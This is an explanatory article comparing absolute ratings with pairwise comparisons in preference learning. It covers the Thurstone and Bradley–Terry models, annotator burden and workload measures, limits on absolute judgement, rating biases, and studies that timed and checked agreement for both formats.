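# Comparisons or Ratings: Annotator Effort and Active Preference Learning

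## Two ways of asking people what they prefer, and how a model learns from the answers

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what a person wants from their answers to questions. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, for example when deciding how a robot should move around its owner or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. The person answering, called the annotator, may be a paid labeller, an expert or the end user. Each question is called a query. In most queries, the annotator either scores one option on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100 (an absolute rating), or picks the better of two options (a comparison). The system uses the answers to build a preference model, which predicts how much the annotator values an option or which of two options they would choose. A preference model that developers use to train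 another system is called a reward model.

The question format affects how much effort each answer takes, how many answers the system needs and how accurate the resulting model is. A format that improves one of these can worsen another.

### The same question asked twice

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) looked for ways to fit a robot's behaviour to ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a user. The researchers needed to know how fast each person wanted the robot to move, how far away it should stop and how often it should announce what it was doing.

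In an absolute rating of speed, the participant says whether the robot should move slowly, at medium speed or fast. In a comparison, the participant sees the robot behave in two different ways and picks the better one. The rating questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. There were 153 comparisons, one for every pair of configurations, and the researchers stopped after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41. At that pace the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

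The study shows how quickly the number of queries can outweigh everything else in annotator effort, but it doesn't show that a comparison is the harder question. The questionnaire asked about one setting at a time, while the comparisons covered every possible pair of configurations. The researchers were also arguing for another method, free spoken or typed feedback, and used exhaustive comparison as a baseline for it to beat. They couldn't check which format gave the more accurate model, because the comparison data were incomplete.

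### The interactive loop

Most systems of this kind assume that each option has a utility, a hidden number that stands for how much the annotator values it. The system never sees utilities. It estimates them from answers, usually in a loop. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, built a clear example, which tunes the vibration of an Xbox game controller to its user:

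1. The program draws a set of candidate vibrations and picks the pair whose answer it expects to be most informative.
2. The participant plays both vibrations, three seconds each, as many times as needed.
3. The participant chooses one and reports how sure the choice was, from 1 to 5.
4. The program records the answer and re-estimates the participant's utilities, giving less weight to unsure answers.
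5. The program goes back to the first step. After 40 answers it stops and recommends the vibration with the highest estimated utility.

The same loop works with ratings if the program shows one vibration and the participant scores it. The first step, active query selection, chooses the next query based on what the answers so far have left uncertain, whereas a simpler system would pick pairs at random. The loop stops when it reaches a fixed budget, though a system could also stop once no remaining query seems likely to change the model much.

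Forty answers cannot cover every vibration the controller can produce, so the fourth step relies on the assumption that similar vibrations have similar utilities. An answer about one pair therefore also shifts the estimates for settings the participant never felt.

Another common approach describes each option by a few features and learns how much weight the annotator gives to each. Suppose the utility of a robot's approach depends only on seconds saved and metres of clearance. Option A saves four seconds and stops half a metre away. Option B saves no time and stops a metre and a half away. If a user picks B, an extra metre of clearance is worth at least four seconds to them, and the system can discard every set of weights that implies otherwise. If the same user would give up a metre of clearance to save eight seconds, a metre is worth between four and eight seconds. *Learning Preferences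 for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes this kind of learning, in which each answer defines a region of weights consistent with it and the system keeps the overlap of all the regions.

People sometimes make mistakes when they answer. If every answer strictly eliminates weights, one careless choice can permanently rule out the correct ones. Practical systems therefore treat answers as noisy evidence, which requires a model of how people's utilities affect their answers.

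### Three models of an answer

The model for ratings is the simplest:

score for A = u(A) + noise

Here u(A) is the utility of option A. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of scoring an image from 0 to 100 for its relevance to the search query "Internet". If the image's utility is 70 and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of the scores will fall between 60 and 80, and the average of many scores will be close to 70. This depends on calibration, that is, on each point of the scale keeping the same meaning across items, days and annotators.

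For comparisons, the oldest of the standard models comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people are inconsistent. The same handwriting sample strikes the same judge as better on some occasions than on others. Thurstone treated each impression as a draw from a bell curve centred on the sample's usual value, and supposed that the judge prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, known as Case V, all the bell curves have the same spread σ and the two impressions vary independently. The difference between them then follows a bell curve too, with spread √2 × σ, which gives

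P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 × σ) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The Bradley–Terry model, the one that most work on language models uses, replaces the bell curve with a logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If a user's utility is 2.0 for a slow approach and 0.9 for a fast one, the difference is 1.1, and the probability that the user chooses the slow approach is 1/(1 + e^−1.1), or about 0.75. With equal utilities the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 2.2 it is 0.90. An equivalent form gives each option a strength π, equal to e raised to its utility, and sets the probability of choosing A over B to π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry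 rediscovered it in 1952.

The choice between the two comparison models rarely matters much. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) sets the units of Thurstone's model so that a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.75. A difference of 2 then gives 0.91, close to the 0.90 from doubling the difference in the Bradley–Terry example. Hamilton and colleagues also report that the fitted models are usually very similar.

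Fitting either model means finding the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. If 23 of 30 answers favour A over B, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry difference in utility is the logarithm of 23/7, or about 1.2. When utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the clearance example, fitting reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features (*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Stanford course slides). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the same fit for language models, with a neural network computing the utility of each reply.

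These models use inconsistency among the answers to estimate how much better one option is than another. If all 30 answers favour A, the data show that A is better but put no upper limit on how much better, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk deal with this by building into the model an expectation that differences are moderate.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

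Both comparison formulas contain only the difference u(A) − u(B), so adding 100 to every utility leaves each predicted probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine utilities only up to a constant shift, and researchers choose the constant by convention. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set one option's utility to 0, while Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, require the utilities to add up to 0.

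The convention is harmless if the system only has to find the best option, but it matters if the system has to determine whether any option is good enough. A user who enjoys every approach the robot makes and a user who finds them all frightening could give identical answers when comparing them. Ratings can distinguish these users if both use the scale in the same way.

The same gap appears within a data set if comparisons don't link all the items. Suppose annotators compare photographs with photographs and drawings with drawings, but never one with the other. Each group then has its own free constant, and the data cannot show whether the best drawing beats the worst photograph. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore assume throughout that a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other.

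### What the answers cost

Annotator burden is the total time, mental effort and fatigue that the queries cost the annotator. A rough identity helps to keep its parts separate:

annotator burden = number of queries × (time to take in the options + time to decide) + fatigue

No one can calculate this sum exactly, because fatigue isn't measured in seconds. Fatigue has its own term because it builds up over a session and can outlast the task. In the kitchen study, one participant went straight from the comparisons to the spoken-feedback task and was so tired by then that their scores raised the group's averages for effort and frustration.

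The time inside the brackets varies a good deal with the material. Participants in the controller study needed 763 seconds on average for 40 comparisons, or about 19 seconds each, including six seconds to play both vibrations once. In the kitchen study, a comparison took about 44 seconds, probably in large part because participants had to watch videos. Annotators usually have to take in two options for a comparison and only one for a rating, so a comparison is quicker overall only if the decision is easier by enough to make up for the extra time.

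Comparisons can also require more queries than ratings. A set of n options forms n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 options, 45 for 10 and 190 for 20. If ten video clips take ten seconds each to watch, and an annotator needs five seconds to score a clip or two seconds to choose between a pair, rating every clip once takes 10 × 15 = 150 seconds. Comparing every pair takes 45 × 22 = 990 seconds, more than six times as long, even though each decision takes less than half the time. Experiments on image quality often multiply the count further, because the annotator repeats the comparisons for several images and more than once for each. With ten versions of each of five images and three repetitions, the total is 45 × 5 × 3 = 675 comparisons.

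That arithmetic is biased against comparisons in two ways. First, one noisy rating per option may not be enough, and five ratings per clip would bring the rating job to 750 seconds. Second, a system seldom needs every pair. The vibrations in the controller study varied continuously along four dimensions, so the number of possible pairs was practically unlimited, but the program made its recommendation after 40 answers.

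### How researchers measure burden

The most direct measure of annotators' effort is time, either per answer or for the whole task. Time doesn't show much about how hard they had to think, so researchers usually combine it with other measures.

Agreement is a second measure. If annotators often contradict one another, or themselves, the question is probably hard to answer, and the system will need more answers to average out the noise. Scores and choices are different kinds of answer, so Shah, Parekh and colleagues converted scores into choices to compare agreement across the two formats. An annotator who gave one image 80 and the next 60 counted as preferring the first, and a tie counted as half an error. Where a correct answer existed, as with the area of a circle, they counted mistakes instead, which is a stronger test because annotators can all agree on a wrong answer.

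Researchers usually measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a low performance score means they felt successful. In the full version, they also compare these six sources of workload in pairs, and the 15 comparisons determine how much each rating counts toward the overall score. Some researchers skip the comparisons to save time, though *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full version yields more insight and places a reasonable burden on participants. The questionnaire began in aviation and has spread far beyond it. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed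 it.

The separate scales are often more useful than the total. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared the workload of answering comparison queries with that of guiding a robot by hand to demonstrate a task. Physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations, and the researchers found no evidence that the comparisons were more mentally demanding. The demonstration figures came from an earlier study, so differences between the two experiments may explain some of the gap. Some researchers also ask directly how easy it was to choose. *CRED* (2026), another robotics study, asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, their agreement that choosing between the robot's movements was easy.

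Zhang and colleagues report an average workload score of 3.71 on a scale from 0 to 20, which suggests that 40 comparisons were light work. But nobody in that study rated the vibrations one by one, so the score cannot show that comparisons were lighter work than ratings. NASA-TLX scores are also absolute ratings, so two people who found a task equally tiring may mark it differently. In the kitchen study, every participant tried every format, in varied order, which reduced that problem.

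## Why comparing two options is often easier than scoring one

Suppose an annotator has to score a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. To turn their impression of the reply into a number, they have to remember what a typical 3 or 4 looks like, decide where this reply falls, and check the score against earlier ones. If they gave a slightly worse reply a 4 an hour ago, a 3 now would be inconsistent.

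A comparison removes most of the work of scoring. The annotator forms an impression of each reply and reports which is better. They don't need to know how good either reply is, or how far apart the two are, because the answer depends only on the sign of the difference. The answer also doesn't have to fit a scale they have already used for hundreds of other replies.

### Errors that cancel out

Comparisons have another advantage, which Thurstone's model makes precise. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in a handwriting sample. If the judge is looking at two samples, the mood lifts both impressions, and the difference between them stays about the same. Thurstone represented this with a correlation, r, between the errors in the two impressions. If each impression has spread σ, the spread of the difference is

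σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

When r = 0, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × σ, as in Case V. As r approaches 1, the noise in the comparison shrinks to zero. Suppose two images have utilities of 70 and 65, and each impression has a standard deviation of 10. The annotator picks the better image 64% of the time if r is 0, 69% if r is 0.5 and 87% if r is 0.9. An annotator who scores one image on Monday and the other on Friday gets little of this benefit, because their mood may be quite different on the two days.

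Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample can make the one next to it look worse. This contrast makes r negative and adds noise. He expected it to be slight for complex items such as handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of grey.

### How few levels people can identify

Psychologists have long studied how well people can turn an impression into a number. In an absolute identification experiment, each item in a set has its own number, such as 1 for the quietest tone and 10 for the loudest. The participant hears one tone at a time and tries to name its number. The task resembles rating, except that every answer is right or wrong.

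*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) brought together the early results. In one experiment, listeners identified tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second by number and heard the correct number after each attempt. They never confused the tones when there were two or three, rarely when there were four, and often when there were five or more.

Miller expressed the limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another bit. Identifying 14 tones perfectly would convey 3.8 bits per answer, but the listeners' answers levelled off at about 2.5. Experiments on other senses found similar limits:

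| What participants judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | about 5 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | about 10 |

Miller's average over all the dimensions he considered was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. He remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer ones added little. The pointer experiment supports that intuition, since participants who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed about as much information as those who could name only the positions that actually occurred.

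*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people could tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when the set contained only those two. People identified the same items much less accurately when they were part of a larger set, even though they could hear or see the differences.

The limit applies to items that vary in a single respect. People recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways at once. Extra dimensions help, but their separate limits don't simply add up. Listeners who judged both pitch and loudness conveyed 3.1 bits, while the limits for each alone total 4.8. Chatbot replies also differ in many ways, so annotators can easily tell them apart. But an overall score places the replies on one dimension, so a similar limit probably applies, though the laboratory tasks had correct answers and a preference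 doesn't.

Practice can raise the limit, at least for some materials. In *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2009), 12 people identified 30 lines of different lengths over ten sessions. The information in their answers rose by about 0.8 bits and showed no sign of levelling off. Older studies with tones had found little improvement, even after 12,000 trials. All these participants were told the correct answer after a mistake, but nobody can tell users the correct scores for their own preferences.

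### Judging each item against the last one

Stewart and his co-authors explain the limit by supposing that people judge each item against the one before it, not against a stable scale in memory. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the participant answers 6. On this account, an absolute judgement is itself a comparison, but the participant must also estimate the size of the difference and add it to the previous number.

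The errors people make fit this account quite well. Answers lean towards the previous item and slightly away from earlier ones. In an experiment with ten tones, Stewart and colleagues found that participants were right more than 98% of the time when a tone repeated the previous one. Overall, their answers conveyed at most about 1.4 bits, less than it takes to identify three tones.

The researchers also gave false feedback on 5% of trials, telling participants that the tone's number was one step away from its true value. The next answer shifted in the same direction by 0.57 of a step on average. The model predicts a full step, and the researchers suggested that the shift was smaller because participants were also using some memory of the tone before the one with false feedback.

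Other psychologists dispute this explanation. In *Is absolute identification always relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected that the model predicts people's choices but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could reproduce only by fitting other results less well. In *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart replied that the model does predict both, although it underestimates the effect of large jumps.

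In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent directly tested the supposed mental step of comparing each item with the previous one. They showed 16 students one line at a time and asked by how many sizes it differed from the line before. Even when the two lines were identical, only 35% of answers were correct. The researchers concluded that people probably identify an item by comparing it with long-term memories of the whole set.

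Preference learning doesn't depend on which account is right, because in both, someone who judges an item on its own has to compare it with something in memory. In a side-by-side comparison, both options are in view. Another experiment by Guest and colleagues suggests how much this helps. Participants saw a line together with all eight possible matches and picked the one of the same length. They were more accurate than when they had to name the line's number from memory, though they took longer because they had eight lines to check.

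### How ratings go wrong

If people don't have a stable scale in memory, they have trouble keeping their ratings calibrated, and different people end up using the same scale differently. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of one reviewer who awards five stars to any product that isn't bad and another who saves five stars for products that exceed expectations. A product's average rating then depends partly on who rated it. Labels don't fully solve the problem, because the step from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may not be the same size as the step from "moderately" to "strongly negative".

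Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that even one person's scale can vary substantially from day to day, despite careful training. It can also depend on what else is in the session. The researchers who built LIVE, a popular image-quality data set, collected scores in seven sessions, each covering one type of distortion, such as blur or noise. A given score meant something different in each session, so they had to run eight more experiments, in which people rescored some of the images, to put all the images on one scale.

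*The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (2025) analysed 400 million reviews on 33 platforms and found that the share of five-star ratings was 3% lower at weekends in relative terms, and the share of one- to three-star ratings was 6% higher. A drift in reviewers' standards could explain this, but so could different people writing reviews at weekends, or worse experiences on those days.

Ratings also often bunch at one score. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot. Customers gave 44% of the conversations the top score of 5, but an expert who reviewed 50 of these gave 27 a 4 or less. Bunching can hide real preferences, since Amazon's Alexa team had found in internal studies that users could clearly rank conversations they had given the same score. In the laboratory, answers can bunch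 in the middle instead, as they did in the tone experiments of Stewart and his co-authors.

Finally, each rating affects the next. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) examined over two million Yelp reviews and more than four million Amazon reviews of films and television. After giving one star, reviewers tended to rate the next item above their own average, and after five stars they tended to rate it below. The effect faded over several reviews and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's reviews. The previous rating accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the Yelp ratings.

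Such effects extend to moral judgements. Vinson and colleagues describe a 1968 experiment by Allen Parducci in which participants rated poisoning a neighbour's barking dog as more evil after considering the theft of a hotel towel than after considering the use of guns on striking workers.

The direction of the influence depends on the task. In the tone experiments, answers moved towards the previous item, but in the reviews and moral judgements they moved away from it. Applying the same correction to every set of ratings therefore can't remove the influence of earlier items. Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong effects of preceding items when people sorted simple stimuli into categories (*Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*).

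Comparisons avoid errors that come from how annotators use the scale. An annotator who scores every option 20 points too high still ranks them in the same order, as does one who spreads scores twice as widely as everyone else. But good design can make ratings much more dependable. When Han and colleagues tested several ways of scoring how positive a product review was, a simple slider proved reliable and efficient. They considered their own comparison-based method too expensive for large data sets.

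### Can't ratings simply be converted into comparisons?

Different scores for two options imply a choice between them and also suggest how much better one is, which a single choice doesn't. Ratings may therefore seem to contain at least as much information as comparisons.

The data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe, appears to support this. Choices worked out from scores therefore cannot be more informative than the scores.

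But the theorem covers only choices derived from scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues argue that people don't compare options by silently scoring each one and checking which score is higher, so the theorem need not apply to direct choices. In all seven of their tasks, direct choices contained fewer errors or disagreements than choices derived from scores. That would be unlikely if people made direct choices by scoring both options first.

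In the earlier example, two images have utilities of 70 and 65. If the annotator scores them separately, with independent errors of 10 points, the better image gets the higher score 64% of the time. If the annotator sees them together and r is 0.9, they choose the better one 87% of the time. No calculation on the two separate scores can match that accuracy, because the side-by-side judgement is a new observation with less noise.

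Converting scores into choices also loses pairs to ties. Given the distribution of scores in the Alexa data, about 28% of randomly chosen pairs would be tied. For pairs with different scores, Liang and his co-authors checked the implied order against experts' direct comparisons. The two disagreed on 45% of pairs one point apart, little better than chance, and on 16% of pairs four points apart. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between what customers and experts liked.

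Ratings can still provide more information than comparisons if their noise is low enough, especially when the size of a difference matters. A single choice between two options conveys at most one bit, while Miller's listeners conveyed about 2.5 bits with a single number.

### When comparing is the harder task

A comparison is easiest when the annotator can take in both options at a glance. With two long reports or videos, the annotator may have forgotten much of the first by the end of the second, so the comparison again relies on memory. Stewart and his co-authors cite ten studies in which memory for a simple stimulus faded quickly as time passed or other items intervened. Guest and his co-authors' result with repeated lines suggests the same difficulty. Reports are much richer than lines and tones, so people may remember them better, but annotators will probably still need to go back and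 check. Letting them replay or reread both options helps but takes more time.

Trade-offs can also make comparisons difficult. If one robot is faster and another keeps a safer distance, the annotator has to decide how many seconds a metre of clearance is worth. An overall rating requires the same decision in principle, but a comparison makes the trade-off harder to ignore. The annotator may also weigh speed against distance differently from one pair to the next. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that this can produce intransitive answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

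Suppose three robots have these scores, with higher numbers better:

| Robot | Speed | Clearance | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A user who picks whichever robot is better in more respects will choose A over B for speed and clearance, B over C for speed and quietness, and C over A for clearance and quietness. No set of utilities can reproduce all three choices, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. If the user gives each of these answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the robots equal utilities and treats the pattern as noise. Some models represent such preferences with several dimensions, but their results are harder to interpret.

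A cycle can also arise by chance. If an annotator has no preference among three options and answers each pair at random, two of the eight possible sets of answers, or a quarter, form a cycle. Researchers need repeated answers to tell a real cycle from guesswork. Scores for three options can never form a cycle because numbers always have an order, so the lack of a cycle doesn't mean the annotator has resolved the trade-off.

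Near ties are hard to compare, even when the items are simple, and they tend to take longer to answer. Thurstone's model assumes that the judge reports the sign of any difference, however small, but he acknowledged that this probably isn't quite true of very small differences. Near ties cause no special trouble for ratings, since the annotator can give both options the same score.

A near tie can lead to a misleading answer, depending partly on which answers the annotator is allowed to give. In a forced choice, an annotator who sees no difference still has to pick one option, and a single guess is recorded exactly like a firm preference. Over many answers this does little harm, because the guesses split evenly and the model correctly estimates that the utilities are close.

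Adding a "no preference" button avoids such guesses, but the model then needs extra parameters to describe when people press it, and more data to estimate them. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore recommend forced choices in most cases. Liang and colleagues let their experts answer "cannot tell" and then left those pairs out of their test data, which made the remaining labels more dependable but also removed many of the hardest cases. Asking annotators how sure they are, as in the game-controller study, is a compromise that keeps every answer but gives the doubtful ones less weight.

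### Biases that remain

Annotators may favour the option they see first, or the one on the left, regardless of its quality. A simple way to represent this is to add a constant b to the utility of the first option:

P(first option preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(first) − u(second) + b))

If b is 0.3 and the two options are equally good, the annotator chooses the first one 57% of the time. A system that always shows its newest candidate first would then overestimate the quality of new candidates. Showing each option first half the time stops the bias from favouring either one, though individual answers are still noisier than they would be without the bias.

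Earlier experience can influence choices as well as ratings. Vinson and his co-authors describe a 2009 experiment by Olivola and Sagara, in which participants chose between a risky option and a safer one when lives were at stake. People accepted more risk where small disasters were common than where large ones were common. Differences in how they used a rating scale can't explain the result, because they were choosing between options.

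Comparisons also don't remove differences in taste. Thurstone thought it safe to combine answers from many judges as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. If half of a robot's users want it to hurry and half want it to slow down, each speed will win about half the comparisons. A model that combines everyone's answers will treat this as a near tie, even though every user has a strong preference.

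## Measured time, agreement and workload in studies that tried both formats

Several research teams have had people judge the same material using both comparisons and ratings. They timed the answers, checked how often people agreed and, less often, asked how hard the work was. Comparisons were usually faster and produced more agreement, but the size of the advantage depends on what counts as one answer and how much of the material the annotators had already seen.

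### Time per answer

In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees, all experienced assessors of search results, to judge how relevant web pages were to 51 real searches, such as "binghamton" and "soda pop and oral hygiene". The pages were the top five results from each of three search engines, about 12 different pages per search. In one interface, the assessors labelled each page Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. In another, they saw two pages and had to pick the more relevant one, even if the two seemed equal.

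The median comparison took 2.87 seconds and the median rating took 6.33. All six assessors were faster at comparing, though the gap ranged from about one second (2.09 against 3.21) to more than five (2.72 against 8.20).

The assessors seldom had to read two new web pages in the three seconds a comparison took. After each choice, the preferred page stayed on the screen and a new one appeared beside it, so they usually knew one of the two already. To allow for this, the researchers looked separately at judgements in which a page appeared for the first time. The median comparison then took 3.89 seconds, still well below 6.33. This correction is incomplete because the page next to the new one was often familiar, and comparing two unfamiliar pages would presumably take longer. The comparison screen also had a "Bad" button that removed a hopeless page from all later pairs, so some of the quickest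 answers may not have been comparisons.

Another experiment timed decisions separately from viewing. In *Why rate when you could compare?*, Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018) showed 56 students photographs of 82 men. The students rated each man's strength from 1 to 7 and, in another part of the session, chose the stronger of two men. They gave 82 answers in each format, and looked at the photographs for two seconds before each question appeared. They then took an average of 0.64 seconds to choose between two men and 1.00 second to rate one. Comparisons therefore took about two-thirds as long as ratings, or 36% less time. The paper's abstract calls them two-thirds quicker, which overstates the difference. With the two seconds of viewing included, comparisons took only 12% less time.

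Videos are a harder test for comparisons because they can't be taken in at a glance. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) used short clips of an animated character gesturing as it spoke. On a comparison page, participants chose which of two clips had the more human-like movements, or called them equal. On a rating page, they scored two clips from 1 to 5. The 100 participants who passed the attention checks took about 25 seconds per comparison page and 31 seconds per rating page.

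Comparisons saved those six seconds per page, but a rating page required two answers, so a single rating took about 15 seconds, less than a comparison. Participants could also play both clips at once on the comparison page but not on the rating page, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to the difference.

Results from another study are less favourable to comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged paintings in both formats. Individual experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per rating and from 21 to 28 seconds per comparison, so the fastest raters took less time per answer than anyone took to compare. The software required at least 5 seconds of viewing for one painting and 10 for a pair, which favoured ratings. But the experts did the ratings first, so they may have recognised paintings when comparing them.

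By contrast, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing artworks was substantially faster than rating them, but the timings come from only five people.

### Fewer answers or faster answers?

Shah and colleagues timed whole tasks rather than single answers. They gave each of their seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly assigned each worker to either score the items or compare them. Workers earned 20 cents in both formats. Since nobody did the same task in both formats, practice in one couldn't affect the other.

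The table counts wrong answers as errors for the five tasks with a correct answer, and disagreements between workers as errors for the taglines and search results. The last column is calculated from the reported times, using an assumption explained below.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring | Time per comparison ÷ time per score, if each item appeared in one pair |
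|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s | 1.47 |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s | 1.08 |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s | 0.55 |
| Estimating ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s | 0.89 |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s | 0.55 |
| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s | 0.99 |
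| Judging image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s | 1.14 |

Workers who compared items finished every task sooner, but they may also have had fewer questions to answer. The researchers write that the comparison version presented the scoring questions in pairs, but they don't say how many pairs each worker saw. If each item appeared in only one pair, ten photographs would require ten age estimates but only five comparisons, which would halve the time even if a comparison took as long as an estimate.

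The last column shows that, if each item appeared once, a comparison was much faster than a score only for spelling mistakes and distances. A comparison took almost the same time as a score for piano notes, and longer for taglines, circles and search results.

There is some evidence about which tasks this applies to. The researchers left the age task out of a later analysis because its comparisons didn't link all the photographs, which is what separate pairs would produce. They kept the spelling, distance and piano tasks, so the comparisons in those tasks must have linked every item, as their method requires. If all workers saw the same pairs, each worker needed at least 15 comparisons to link the 16 distances. A comparison then took at most 6 seconds, while an estimate took 19, so the time saved on distances was real. If different workers saw different pairs, each worker could still have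 answered only half as many questions.

Another problem with the spelling task is that workers who compared paragraphs were wrong 40% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some may have glanced at the paragraphs and picked one without counting anything. Comparisons are particularly easy to answer without doing the work, so a quick answer doesn't always mean the question was easy.

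The error rates are more convincing than the times because, as percentages, they don't depend directly on the number of questions. Comparing had a lower error rate than rating, by margins ranging from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for distances.

### Agreement between annotators

The web-page assessors often disagreed about labels. When one assessor labeled a page Good, another gave it the same label only 29% of the time. To compare the two formats, Carterette and colleagues converted the labels into preferences. A second assessor agreed with a direct preference about 75% of the time and with a preference inferred from labels about 66% of the time.

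Some of this difference depends on how the researchers handled ties. Two pages with the same label imply no preference, so the researchers treated each tie as a coin flip, which gives 50% agreement. They then checked the effect of higher agreement on ties. Direct preferences stayed significantly ahead up to about 70%, while inferred preferences were significantly ahead above 80%. Agreement above 80% seems unlikely, because assessors agreed on only about 75% of all direct comparisons, and pairs with equal labels are probably harder than average.

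A third interface let assessors mark one page as "definitely" better. When one assessor did so, another made the same definite choice at most a quarter of the time. People may therefore agree on which option is better but not on how strong the preference is, which is a reason for caution about systems that ask for both.

Wolfert and Kucherenko also found higher agreement for comparisons. The estimated reliability of the average answer of 12 participants was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. Agreement beyond chance among individual participants was low in both formats, at 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings.

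The choice of pairs can exaggerate such differences. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. Two people agreed on 95% of comparisons, whereas the correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.65. But most of the pairs differed by about two points or more on the five-point scale, according to earlier ratings. Almost any annotator would get such pairs right, and the participants did not have to choose between captions of similar quality, where disagreement is most likely. In the small art study, comparisons raised agreement for some people and lowered it for others.

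### Seeing both options or choosing between them

A comparison changes two things at once. The annotator sees both options together, and also gives a different kind of answer. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested three formats that help to separate these effects:

- Annotators saw one translation at a time and marked each error, with its type and severity. The errors determined the score.
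- They saw two translations of the same text side by side and marked the errors in each.
- They saw two translations side by side and chose the better one or called them about the same, without marking errors.

The annotators were professional translators, and the same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The researchers converted every result into a preference or a tie and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees.

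| Languages | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better translation improved agreement only slightly. Agreement improved most when annotators saw two German translations together but still judged the errors in each. This suggests that some of the benefit of comparisons comes from seeing both options together, and that rating options side by side could provide it too.

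Annotators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When both Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it consistently 68% of the time, compared with 27% when they saw the translations separately. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. With both translations in view, an annotator who notices a mistake in one can immediately look for it in the other.

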